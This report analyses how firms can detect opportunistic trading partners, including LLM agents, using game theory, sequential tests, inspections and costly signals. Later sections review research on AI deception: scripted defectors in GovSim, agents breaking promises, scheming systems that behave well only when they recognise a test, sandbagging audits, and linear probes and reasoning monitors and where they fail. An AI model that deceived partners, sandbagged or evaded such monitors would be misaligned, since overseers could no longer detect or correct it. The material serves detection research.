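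In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat version experimentally and reported that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a similar problem, in which one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. An agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. This can support long relationships without binding contracts, but Sobel also identifies situations in which it is in an agent's interest "to cash in on his reputation".

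An opportunist whose partner plays grim trigger can earn more by waiting to cheat. Suppose they have a twelve-month contract, with b = 3 and c = 1. If the opportunist cheats in the first month, it earns 3 in total. If it waits until the last month, it earns 2 a month for eleven months and then 3, for a total of 25, compared with 24 for an honest agent. When the stakes stay the same, a betrayal at the end does limited damage. The partner still earns 21, which is 3 less than it would have earned from a full year of cooperation but much more than the 0 it would have earned by refusing to deal.

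### Why a record at low stakes does not carry over

Opportunists are more dangerous when one round is worth much more than the others. With δ at 0.8, refusing to release a part normally saves 1 and forfeits future cooperation worth 8. In a round with ten times the usual stakes, refusing saves 10 but forfeits only 8.

A record of ordinary months, whether five or fifty, can't be used to predict how a selfish agent will behave in that round, because cooperation was in its interest every time. With these payoffs, betrayal becomes worthwhile when one round is worth more than 8 times the usual amount. This threshold falls to 2 times if δ is 0.5 and rises to 18 times if δ is 0.9.

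A permanent increase in stakes is much safer than a temporary one. If every future order is also ten times larger, refusing saves 10 but forfeits 80. The purchasing agent's firm should therefore worry most about an unusually large order followed only by small ones, or the last large order before its partner's needs shrink.

### Counting defections

Some opportunists are less patient and cheat now and then at ordinary stakes. A firm can look for them with a sequential test, which updates the odds that an agent is an opportunist after every round. Suppose reciprocators defect by accident in 5% of rounds and opportunists defect in 20%. An opportunist is then four times as likely to defect in a given round, so each defection multiplies the odds by 4. Each cooperative round multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

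Three defections in ten rounds multiply the odds by

4³ × 0.842⁷ ≈ 19.

If the firm began with a 10% suspicion, the odds were 1 to 9. They are now about 2.1 to 1, or a probability of about 68%.

| Defections in ten rounds | Share of reciprocators | Share of opportunists | Suspicion, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 10.7% | 2% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 26.8% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 30.2% | 31% |
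| 3 | 1.0% | 20.1% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 91% |

Ten rounds are not enough to catch most opportunists. A rule that flags any agent with three or more defections in that time would wrongly flag only about 1% of reciprocators, but it would miss about two-thirds of opportunists. If the firm keeps counting defections until it is 90% sure the agent is an opportunist, an opportunist will go undetected for about 31 rounds on average, or more than two and a half years of monthly trading.

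The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If reciprocators make mistakes in 10% of rounds instead of 5%, three defections in ten raise the suspicion to only 28%. The calculation assumes that accidents are independent. If a strike at the carrier makes three deliveries fail in a row, the firm should count them as one accident.

Even a 68% suspicion does not justify stopping trade at ordinary stakes. An agent that defects in 20% of rounds still delivers a benefit of 3 in the other 80%, so releasing stock to it earns 1.4 a month on average. But the firm should withhold an unusually large order, and keep responding to defections so that the defection rate does not rise above 20%.

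The test cannot detect a patient opportunist before it betrays. If the agent behaves exactly like a reciprocator until then, including making mistakes as often, its behavior in each round is equally likely from either type. Each round therefore multiplies the firm's odds by 1, leaving them unchanged.

The test can give false reassurance. If every opportunist would cheat a fifth of the time, as the test requires, ten rounds without a defection lower the estimated probability that an agent is an opportunist from 10% to 2%. But if half of opportunists are patient and cooperate until betrayal pays, that probability is still about 6% after ten rounds, and it never falls below about 5%, however long the good behaviour continues.

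### Scripted defectors among LLM agents

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) set out to study agents that appear cooperative at first, build credibility and then gradually defect. They sorted uncooperative behaviour into six types, each based on an idea from game theory or the social sciences.

| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share, often behind polite language |
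| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises while planning to defect |
| Threat | Threatens others to make them give up resources |
| Punishment | Harms rule-breakers or rivals, even at its own expense |
| First-mover advantage | Acts early to leave others with worse options |
| Panic buying | Defects early for fear that others will |

They tested these behaviours in GovSim, an environment in which LLM agents discuss how to use a shared resource and then decide how much to take. Each simulation had four agents, one of which was uncooperative, and lasted up to twelve rounds, ending early if the resource ran out.

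Before the simulation began, a generator wrote five plans for the uncooperative agent, each specifying what it would say and take in every round. A verifier rejected plans that broke the rules or did not fit the intended behaviour. A scorer then chose the best plan based on how well it matched that behaviour, its likely gain, its persuasiveness and how hard it would be to detect. After each round, a refiner adjusted the rest of the plan to what had happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled all four roles, while the agents ran on six other models.

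| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one defector | Excessive use, all cooperative | Excessive use, one defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0% | 76.7% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0% | 80.0% |

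Excessive use is the share of decisions that took more than the resource could sustain. According to the paper's abstract, cooperative agents kept the resource going for all twelve rounds in every simulation, but only groups running the two GPT models did. Even without a defector, groups running Mistral 7B exhausted it after one round. For the GPT models, one defector cut survival by about half or more and reduced the average amount each agent collected from 120 units to 55 or fewer.

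These averages cover all six behaviours, most of which do not involve building trust. The sample greedy plan takes 25 units from the first round and includes the message "Going all in from the start." The scorer still gave this plan full marks for being hard to detect, so the scorer's detection scores deserve little confidence. The resource lasted longer under strategic deception than under greed or first-mover advantage. A slower collapse gives the other agents more time to notice, but it also gives the deceiver more rounds to take its extra share.

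The experiment shows how much damage a defector can do when someone has written its strategy, but not how often LLM agents would choose such a strategy themselves. The studies of promise-breaking are better evidence of that, since agents in them planned most of their promise-breaking. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also list the lack of any tested countermeasure as a limitation. Their human annotators checked five transcripts for each behaviour, and only for whether the intended behaviour was present.

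The punishment plan also makes betrayal harder to detect, because punishment can look like betrayal. The scripted agent takes no more than 8 units a round until another agent takes 15, and then takes 40 in every later round. This strategy is close to grim trigger. An observer who joined the simulation late would see the punisher taking the most and might blame it for the collapse. A firm needs a record of who defected first to tell the two apart.

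### Looking where betrayal pays

A firm can learn more from the same number of defections if it records how much its partner could have gained by cheating each time, along with what the partner announced and did.

Suppose a partner has defected three times in twenty months, and four of those months had unusually large orders. The sequential test, which ignores order size, raises a 10% suspicion to only 28%. But if all three defections came in those four months, accidents are an unlikely explanation, because three random accidents would all fall in those months only once in 285 cases. Large orders may be harder to fill, however, so the firm should compare the partner with other suppliers handling orders of the same size.

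The firm can use the same record to check whether the partner's messages change before it cheats. An agent that normally promises a specific quantity and date might become vague when a large order arrives. This does not prove bad intent, but the firm can respond before it releases any stock.

The firm can also set up a round in which an opportunist would cheat. With δ at 0.8, it might propose an exchange at nine times the usual stakes, where betrayal would save the partner 9 and forfeit 8. Suppose a reciprocator has a 95% chance of cooperating in that round and an opportunist has a 5% chance. If the partner cooperates, the firm can lower its estimate of the probability that the partner is an opportunist from 10% to about 0.6%. No number of ordinary months could rule out a patient opportunist to that degree. If the partner cheats, the firm loses 9.

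A less expensive version of this test lowers the value of future cooperation. If the contract is due for review and the chance of another meeting has fallen to 0.5, future cooperation is worth only 2 to the partner. An order at three times the usual stakes is then enough to tempt an opportunist, and the firm risks 3 instead of 9. The review has to be real, because otherwise the firm would be sending the partner a false signal.

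A partner that passes this test may still betray the firm on a later order. An opportunist may have cooperated because it estimated a higher chance of another meeting than the firm did, or because it is waiting for higher stakes. Cooperation at nine times the usual stakes is weak evidence of cooperation at fifty times.

### Raising the stakes gradually

Firms often begin with a small order and place larger ones if all goes well. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* gives a theoretical reason for this. In its model, two partners who are unsure about each other jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and partners quickly reveal their types. Good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

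*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) extends this work to a case in which one side sets the size of each project and the other privately knows how much it would gain by betrayal. The same approach can apply to sharing information. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) analyses repeated cheap talk in which the sender does not know how far the receiver's interests differ from its own. If the possible conflict is large, the stakes rise over time in the equilibria the paper considers.

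How fast the stakes grow affects whether an opportunist reveals itself early. Suppose that stakes are multiplied by g each month and that the opportunist's partner plays grim trigger. Cheating now earns 3. Waiting a month earns 2 now and, if the agents meet again, 3g from cheating next month. Waiting is better if

2 + 3δg > 3, or δg > 1/3.

An agent that sees only a 25% chance of another meeting will cheat at once if stakes rise by less than a third each month. If they rise faster, it will wait for a larger gain. Slow growth therefore exposes this agent while little is at stake. An opportunist with δ at 0.8 will wait even if the stakes stay constant, so starting small cannot expose it. The firm can protect itself against such an agent by levelling the stakes off without a final peak, so that betrayal never becomes worthwhile.

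The first order can also be too small. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) reports experiments at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in which each pair played a prisoner's dilemma twice and divided a fixed total stake between the two games. Pairs earned the most when they put about a third of the stake in the first game. When they put in much less, players gave up so little by cooperating in the first game that doing so was no longer a credible signal of how they would play the second.

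Even the best division of the stake between the two games left selfish players an incentive to pretend to be cooperative. With a total stake of 10, a selfish player gave up about 3.3 by cooperating in the first game, and its partner's cooperation in the second was worth 20 to it. Pretending was therefore worthwhile if it raised the partner's chance of cooperating by more than one-sixth. Starting small encouraged cooperation in the first game and so helped pairs earn more, but some of that cooperation came from players who meant to defect in the second.

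In some sessions the players proposed the division themselves, and the computer used one of the two proposals. The share of players who usually proposed putting less than half of the stake in the first game rose from 36% in the first six pairings to 54% in the last six. Over the last ten pairings, pairs earned about 10% more than when the computer set the division at random. When the same divisions were compared, they earned more at middling ones but less at some extreme ones. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a sensible proposal may itself signal an intention to cooperate. An opportunist could learn to make the same proposal, so a firm dealing with AI agents should not give it much weight.

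Trial orders test a supplier's ability better than its honesty. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes firms that use them to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can carry out a large project. A supplier that lacks the skill will probably fail the trial, but one that intends to cheat later has good reason to pass it.

The same distinction applies to advice about AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend staged tests that gradually increase exposure to harm, along with simulations, observational data and attempts to provoke failures. Their guidance is for agents controlled by a single organisation and focuses more on unreliable agents than deceptive ones. A firm dealing with another firm's agent can use the same stages, but it learns less when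 the agent passes the early ones.

### How often to check

The discussion so far has assumed that the partner's actions are visible. A worn part in new packaging is harder to notice than a missing part, and may pass unless someone inspects it. Inspecting every delivery takes time, and most firms check less as they come to trust a supplier.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as checking a partner less often. In their model, an agent must give up some of its payoff to learn whether its partner cooperated. A trusting cooperator plays tit for tat and checks every round until the cooperation it has seen reaches a threshold. After that, it cooperates every round and checks only occasionally, at random. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit for tat for good. A trust exploiter cooperates until the same threshold and then always defects.

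The two compete with tit for tat, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. In the main simulations, a game lasted 50 rounds on average, trust began after three cooperative rounds, and trusting agents then checked a quarter of the time. Two trusting cooperators therefore each check in about 30% of rounds. If each check takes away a quarter of the value of mutual cooperation, each keeps about 93% of that value, compared with 75% for a pair playing tit for tat.

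The exploiter does badly at this rate of checking. On average, it betrays its partner for four rounds before the partner notices, then earns little or nothing for the rest of the game. With the purchasing agents' payoffs, it keeps about 17% of the value of mutual cooperation. If the partner checks in only 4% of rounds, the exploiter betrays it for about 21 rounds and keeps about 69%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting cooperators were the most successful strategy when monitoring costs were moderate. Adding both trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every monitoring cost that Perret and colleagues studied, even though one is designed to exploit the other. At high monitoring costs, unconditional defectors became the most common strategy. In the stag hunt, trust made little difference to cooperation unless agents made mistakes.

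Occasional checking was more useful when agents made mistakes, because a trusting agent misses most of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust raised cooperation the most when agents erred in 2% or 3% of rounds. When the checking rate fell from 25% to 4%, cooperation rose in the stag hunt and in snowdrift but fell in the prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation to defect is stronger.

The purchasing agent's firm can estimate how often it needs to inspect deliveries from its partner's incentives. Suppose it inspects each delivery with probability s and ends the relationship if it finds a worn part. Cheating once saves the partner 1 but risks future cooperation worth 8, so honesty is at least as good for the partner if 8s ≥ 1. The firm therefore needs to inspect at least one delivery in eight. If cheating would save four times as much, it has to inspect half of its deliveries, and at eight times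 as much, all of them. If cheating would save more than that, even certain detection does not deter a selfish partner.

A firm that follows this rule will find few worn parts, and may conclude that it no longer needs to check. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, points out that the amount of mimicry depends on efforts to detect it, and those efforts depend on how much mimicry there is. Less checking makes cheating more profitable, so cheating increases until checking is worthwhile again.

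Predictable checks can also be exploited. The exploiter in Perret and colleagues' model starts cheating exactly when its partner relaxes. The model assumes that this threshold is fixed and that lost trust never returns, though Perret and colleagues note that a more realistic version could change either assumption. If a firm stops inspecting after the twelfth good delivery, an observant partner can learn when to start sending worn parts. It can't learn this if inspections are random and continue throughout the relationship.

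### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that can tell when someone is checking can behave well during checks and cheat the rest of the time, without waiting for trust to build up. AI safety researchers use "scheming" for AI systems that appear to share their developers' goals in training but pursue other goals when oversight relaxes. Perret and colleagues compare such a system to their trust exploiter, and the expense of an audit to the monitoring cost.

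Good conduct in a test is evidence of good conduct elsewhere only if an opportunist would have behaved differently. An opportunist that recognised the earlier check, at nine times the usual stakes, as a check could behave exactly like a reciprocator, and in that case the result would not distinguish the two.

| Share of opportunists that recognise the test | Suspicion after a pass, starting from 10% |
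|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Half | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

If most opportunists recognise the test, a pass is almost no evidence that an agent will keep cooperating. Repeating the test helps little if the same feature reveals it each time, because the same opportunists will keep passing. A failure is still informative, since an agent that cheats when it may be under observation is unlikely to be more honest when unobserved.

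The standard games are easy for a model to recognise. It has probably read many descriptions of the public goods game in training, and a prompt that lists payoffs and asks for one of two actions does not look much like a request for parts. A developer could also train a model to behave well in those games without affecting how it trades. The firm's checks will be harder to recognise if they use its normal order forms, arrive at irregular times and involve parts it needs. They also have to put real stock at risk, so the firm should keep the amount small enough that it can absorb the loss.

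## Checking reasoning and internal activity for signs of deception

A clean record can't rule out that an agent is waiting for a better opportunity to cheat, or that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. With LLM agents, evaluators can also examine the reasoning an agent writes when it chooses an action and its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

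### What agents write when they break a promise

In the single-round games with assigned announcements, Shi and colleagues also collected the reasoning that came with each choice. They had another model, GPT-5.1, rate 20,428 broken promises on a five-level scale of awareness. The table gives the totals for all nine models.

| Score | What the reasoning contains | Share of broken promises |
|---|---|---|
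| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | The announcement, but not the departure from it | 4.3% |
| 3 | The change of action, in neutral words such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | Words such as "lie", "defect" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Privacy, the chance that others will also deviate, or game theory | 11.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without showing awareness of it in their reasoning, but this is true only if a score of 3 counts as unaware. Just three models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-30B) failed to mention the announcement in more than half of their broken promises.

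A monitor that flags stated intent, meaning reasoning with a score of 4 or 5, would have caught about 16% of these broken promises overall, with 40% of Qwen3-235B's and 2% of GPT-5-nano's. Comparing each announcement with the agent's action would have caught all of them, but only after the agent had acted.

Some of the missed cases may have involved no intent to deceive. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement 83% of the time and broke promises at the rate expected of an agent that ignores its announcements. A partner that trusted it would still be worse off, even though there would be no hidden plan to detect.

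Asking agents for a plan in advance seems to reveal more. In the ten-round games described earlier, agents had already named a different action in their private plans for about 79% of the promises they broke. Those agents used different models and made their own promises, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the 16%.

The scores are uncertain, because one model did all the rating and returned a single digit each time. The scale also mixes awareness with motive. In one top-scoring example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of two fish but caught none, because it did not trust the reported total and wanted to be sure the lake survived.

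A low score is also weak evidence. The prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and some providers, including OpenAI, filter a model's reasoning before anyone else sees it. Even unfiltered reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the action. In another of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B had promised to catch zero fish. It wrote that catching more would violate its promise and concluded that zero was the best choice, but its recorded catch was five.

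Researchers at AI developers have warned against relying too heavily on written reasoning. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers as evidence that monitoring it is fragile under optimisation pressure: *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of several developers. The subtitle of the second paper calls such monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity". If a developer trains a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, the reasoning may look better without the model behaving any better.

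### How a linear probe works

Shi and colleagues suggest combining behavioural measures with probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations instead of its text. A linear probe is a simple classifier, and Rose and colleagues build theirs in roughly this way:

1. Run the model on cases already labelled honest or deceptive, and record its activations at a chosen layer.
2. Rescale each activation so that its average over all cases is zero and its spread is one.
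3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two sets. Scaled to a length of one, these weights form a direction, d.
4. Record the activations z for a new case and compute its score, s = z · d, by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
5. Raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose a model had only two activations and d was (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 1.5 and 1.0 would score 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and activations of −0.5 and 0.5 would score −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. With a threshold of 1, only the first case would raise an alarm. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which have thousands of activations in each layer.

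Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe learns whatever separates its deceptive examples from its honest ones. If every deceptive example contains an instruction to lie, the probe may be detecting the instruction, and could miss an agent that deceives without being told to. Testing a probe on new kinds of cases is therefore much more informative than testing it on cases like those used in training.

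### A game with hidden roles

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran such a test with a text version of the party game of the same name. Most players are Crewmates, who must finish a set of tasks. A few are Impostors, who try to eliminate the Crewmates without being found out. Players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject, so an Impostor has good reason to lie. The prompts contain the rules and each player's objective, but no instruction to lie.

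The researchers trained probes on factual questions, which are much simpler than the game. Each question began with an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest model. The post *Among Us a Sandbox for Agentic Deception* reports that these probes generalised very well to the game. The training questions had nothing to do with spaceships or voting, so the probes must have picked up something broader than the subject matter.

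A probe's high scores could reflect either the player's role or the falsehood of a particular statement. Impostors often say true things, so a probe that gives them high scores throughout is not detecting lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates the two with test data of about 6,500 statements from the game, sorted by the speaker's role (Impostor or Crewmate) and by whether the statement was false. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had to create all 1,616 false Crewmate statements by instructing a model to assert a specific falsehood. They also left out statements that were misleading but not false, though an agent could use these just as well to win trust.

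The purchasing agent's firm would want different probes for different partners. A mimic's promise is false when the mimic makes it, so a probe that detects false statements might catch the mimic. A patient opportunist's promises are true in every ordinary month, so only a probe that detects its overall aim could expose it early. If the agent has no such aim yet and just responds to each month's payoffs, there is nothing to find until a large order arrives. A developer could test its agent with a large order and record its activations as well as its choice.

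### Combining scores from several agents

Agents that are entirely reliable towards each other can also deceive a third party. Two suppliers' purchasing agents might keep every promise they make to each other while cheating a buyer. Rose and colleagues tested whether probes can detect such collusion.

The probes were trained on committees of four agents that voted between two options, using 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. Each scenario had an honest run and a colluding run, in which some members could first talk privately and were instructed to steer the vote to a chosen result while hiding their coordination.

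The researchers compared five ways of combining the agents' results into one score for the group. One takes the highest score of any agent. Another, for groups of four with two colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the agents score 1.1, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1, the highest score is 1.1 and the difference between the averages is 1.0. In an honest committee discussing a sensitive subject, the agents might score 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The highest score is still 1.1, but the difference is only 0.1. Using the difference avoids this false alarm, but it requires knowing how many agents might be colluding. A third method ignores the probe's direction and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

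Rose and colleagues tested four open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Committees in fields left out of training | AUROC of 1.00 for every model |
| Blackjack games in which two players share information through table talk | AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with each model's best method |
| Six new kinds of task, such as code review and news framing | AUROC well above 0.5, but 38% of colluding runs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
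| Two agents approving each other's work without instructions to collude | AUROC of 0.73 with the best method, about 0.5 with three others |

In the blackjack games, Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, did much worse. It caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. No single way of combining scores was best across all models and tests, so a developer would have to choose one without knowing what form the collusion would take.

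The last row is the most relevant to agents that start to deceive unprompted, and it is the least encouraging. A bug in that environment stopped the agents from sending each other enough information to verify their work, but they sometimes approved it anyway. The researchers labelled 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive, but the agents wrote about coordinating in only two of them. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the others were deliberate or the result of poor judgement. The weak result may therefore mean that the probes failed to detect collusion, or that there was little to detect.

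### Removing a direction instead of reading it

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it to decide what to do. To test whether the model uses such information, Lorè and colleagues removed part of the activations and let the game continue.

They worked with two of their small models, Qwen and Falcon, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They averaged the activations for messages about mutual benefit and for messages about putting oneself first, and took the difference as a direction. They gave equal weight to cases in which the partner had just cooperated and just defected, so that the direction did not merely record the partner's last move. Whenever the model chose an action, they replaced its activations h with

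h − (h · d)d.

This sets the score along direction d to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The models wrote their messages as usual.

Removing the direction in the earlier layers made no significant difference. When it was removed at layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers, agents changed their action in 70% of rounds, up from 6%. Removing it at layer 20 in Falcon raised the rate by 58 percentage points. Qwen remained highly confident in each choice but kept alternating between the two actions, so its behavior had not become random.

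Something in that part of the activations therefore affects how the game unfolds, but this does not show that the direction is related to deception. Lorè and colleagues built the direction from what messages were about, not whether they were true, so a reciprocator's promise and a mimic's identical promise would both count as messages about mutual benefit. They also measured how often agents changed their action, rather than whether they kept their promises.

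They also point out that the two kinds of message favour different actions, so the direction may partly represent a preferred move instead of the meaning of the message. They did not repeat the removal with random directions, so removing some other component might have disrupted play as much.

### When most alarms are false

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception at a tolerable rate of false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use software tools under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of the task records that contained falsification when its threshold gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold gave false alarms on 1%.

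The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common deception is. Suppose that a developer monitors 10,000 deals and that 1% of them involve deception. At the rates Rose and colleagues found for new kinds of task, its detector would catch 38% of the deceptive deals and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. It would raise 38 genuine alarms and 99 false ones, so about 28% of its alarms would be genuine.

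| | Deceptive deals | Honest deals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 38 | 99 | 137 |
| No alarm | 62 | 9,801 | 9,863 |

Only 38 of the 137 alarms, or 28%, are genuine. An alarm therefore raises the probability of deception from 1% to 28%, which is enough to justify inspecting a delivery, but most of the flagged agents have done nothing wrong. If there is no alarm, the probability falls only slightly, from 1% to 0.6%. If 10% of deals involved deception, 81% of the alarms would be genuine.

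The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because the new tasks included only 36 honest runs. A detector could raise no false alarms in those runs and still have a true rate of several per cent. If the true rate were 5%, the detector in the example would raise 495 false alarms, and only 7% of all its alarms would be genuine.

Rose and colleagues propose adding up evidence over repeated interactions, much like the sequential test that counts defections, but they leave large-scale tests to future work. In the example, a second alarm about the same agent would raise the suspicion from 28% to 94% if false alarms were independent. They may well not be, because a probe that responds to something harmless in an agent's instructions or usual wording will raise the same false alarm every month.

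### Who can look inside an agent

A model's developer, or a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, can record the model's activations and read its unfiltered reasoning. A firm that rents a model over the internet normally gets no activations and may see only filtered reasoning. The firm on the other side of a trade usually sees only the agent's messages and what it delivers. Rose and colleagues' method for detecting collusion requires activations from every agent in the group, which is realistic mainly when one organisation runs them all.

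*AgentDecept* used a method that needs less access. The researchers fed records of tasks carried out by Gemini agents into a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. A trading partner could try this with an agent's messages, but the probe cannot detect a plan that left no trace in the text, because it uses only the activations of the model reading that text. The benchmark's records also included the agents' work on their tasks, which a partner would not normally see.

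Full access to a model does not guarantee that auditors can reliably detect deception either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise where auditors looked for models that deliberately performed below their ability. Probes were arguably the auditors' most successful method in the first phase. They gave high deception scores across many tests on Cedar, a model that was underperforming on purpose. But in tic-tac-toe, the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. For another model, Oak, an analysis after the exercise found that the scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had received the password that unlocked its full ability. The auditors struggled to trust the probes, which made their predictions worse.

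A developer also has to keep checking its alarm threshold. Rose and colleagues cite a later study of their committee scenarios in which the colluding agents knew someone was monitoring them. The probes still largely ranked colluding runs above honest ones, but the share of colluding runs they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

The purchasing agent's firm could ask its partner for the results of such checks. But a developer or a rival firm has an interest in reporting good results, so the purchasing agent's firm should give them little weight unless an independent auditor with the same access has repeated the test on the version of the agent now in use.

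## Setting a cost that deters false signals

A firm can rarely look inside its partner's agent, but it may be able to change how much an agent must give up to send a false signal. If an agent must give up more to promise fair dealing than a mimic can gain from the promise, mimics have no reason to make it.

The economist Michael Spence worked out this idea for the job market in the 1970s. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but less able students need more effort to earn a degree. If the extra pay that a degree brings is worth the effort for abler students but not for less able ones, only the abler ones will earn degrees. The employer can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if its holders learned nothing useful. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea about animals, the handicap principle. He argued that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of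 quality because only a high-quality male can bear the burden. Many biologists accepted the principle after a 1990 mathematical model by Alan Grafen seemed to confirm it.

A costly signal separates honest senders from false ones when honest senders gain more from being believed, net of the signal's cost. In Spence's example, the difference lies in the cost, because less able students find the same degree harder to earn. Purchasing agents might all pay the same fee, but a reciprocator gains more than a mimic from a partner's trust because its partnership lasts.

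### A fee that only reciprocators will pay

Suppose that an agent must pay an up-front cost, k, before it can announce fair dealing to a partner, and that reciprocators cooperate only with agents that have paid. A mimic that pays earns b once, and then its partner stops cooperating. The fee therefore has to be more than b to keep mimics out. A reciprocator that pays earns b − c every month for as long as the partnership lasts, so it will pay anything up to the total value of those months. The fee works if

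b < k < (b − c) / (1 − δ).

The table gives the range for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Chance of another meeting (δ) | Fees that work | Reciprocator's gain after paying just over 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 3 to 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 to 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 20 | 17 |

A workable fee exists only if δ is greater than c/b, which is also the condition for a promise to be worth keeping in a repeated game. Just above this threshold, the range of workable fees is narrow. With δ at 0.5, a fee of 5 would deter reciprocators as well as mimics, and nobody would trade.

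The fee also has to go outside the partnership, because if the two agents paid each other, the payments would cancel out and a mimic would still gain b. They could instead pay a trading platform, or spend the money on something with no use outside the partnership, such as adapting their ordering software to each other.

These figures apply when an agent pays a separate fee for each partner. If an agent pays once and can show the receipt to ten partners, a mimic can cheat all ten and gain 30. The fee then has to be between 30 and 100 when δ is 0.8. A single large order causes the same problem, because a mimic that cheats on an order at ten times the usual stakes also gains 30.

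A fee of this kind cannot keep out a patient opportunist, because the opportunist earns at least as much as a reciprocator and so will pay any fee that a reciprocator would. Paying the fee therefore suggests that an agent expects to stay for a while, but it does not establish that the agent will cooperate when the stakes rise.

### What honest agents give up

When the fee deters mimics, only reciprocators pay it. The fee has to be more than b, the amount a mimic gains by cheating once, and b is greater than c, the amount the cheated reciprocator loses. A reciprocator therefore pays more to prove itself than it would lose by being cheated once. For the purchasing agents, that means paying over 3 to avoid losing 1.

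The fee can still be worthwhile where mimics are very common. Suppose there is no fee, and a firm tries one partner after another until it finds a reciprocator. If reciprocators make up a share p of the available partners, the firm will meet (1 − p)/p mimics on average and lose 1 to each. When p is 40%, it loses 1.5 on average, which is less than the fee of just over 3. When p is 5%, it loses 19, so it would do much better to pay the fee and deal only with others that have paid. The two options are about equal when a quarter of partners are reciprocators.

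A firm may also lose much more than c when its partner breaks a promise. If the firm turned away another supplier because of the promise, a missing part could stop its production line. The fee a mimic will pay depends on the mimic's gain rather than on the firm's loss, so a modest fee can prevent a much larger loss.

### The cost of cheating

Some biologists now reject the idea that signalling must be costly for honest senders. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that the cost to honest senders does not affect whether honest communication is stable. That cost can be zero or even negative, meaning that the signal benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. Stability depends instead on how costs and benefits change for a sender that exaggerates. The paper also argues that biologists misread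 Grafen's model, in which natural selection favours honest signals despite their cost, not because of it.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) give the everyday example of a child telling their parents about a good grade in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. A child who earned the grade loses nothing by reporting it, and the parents can expect the report to be true because a child who invented the grade would have more to lose. They add that Spence never claimed that honest senders must bear a wasteful cost.

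The same paper reports an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer assigned every sender a high or low quality that the receiver could not see. The sender chose one of two symbols, and the receiver decided whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same amount for giving to a high-quality sender as for refusing a low-quality one. The researchers varied how much more one symbol cost than the other.

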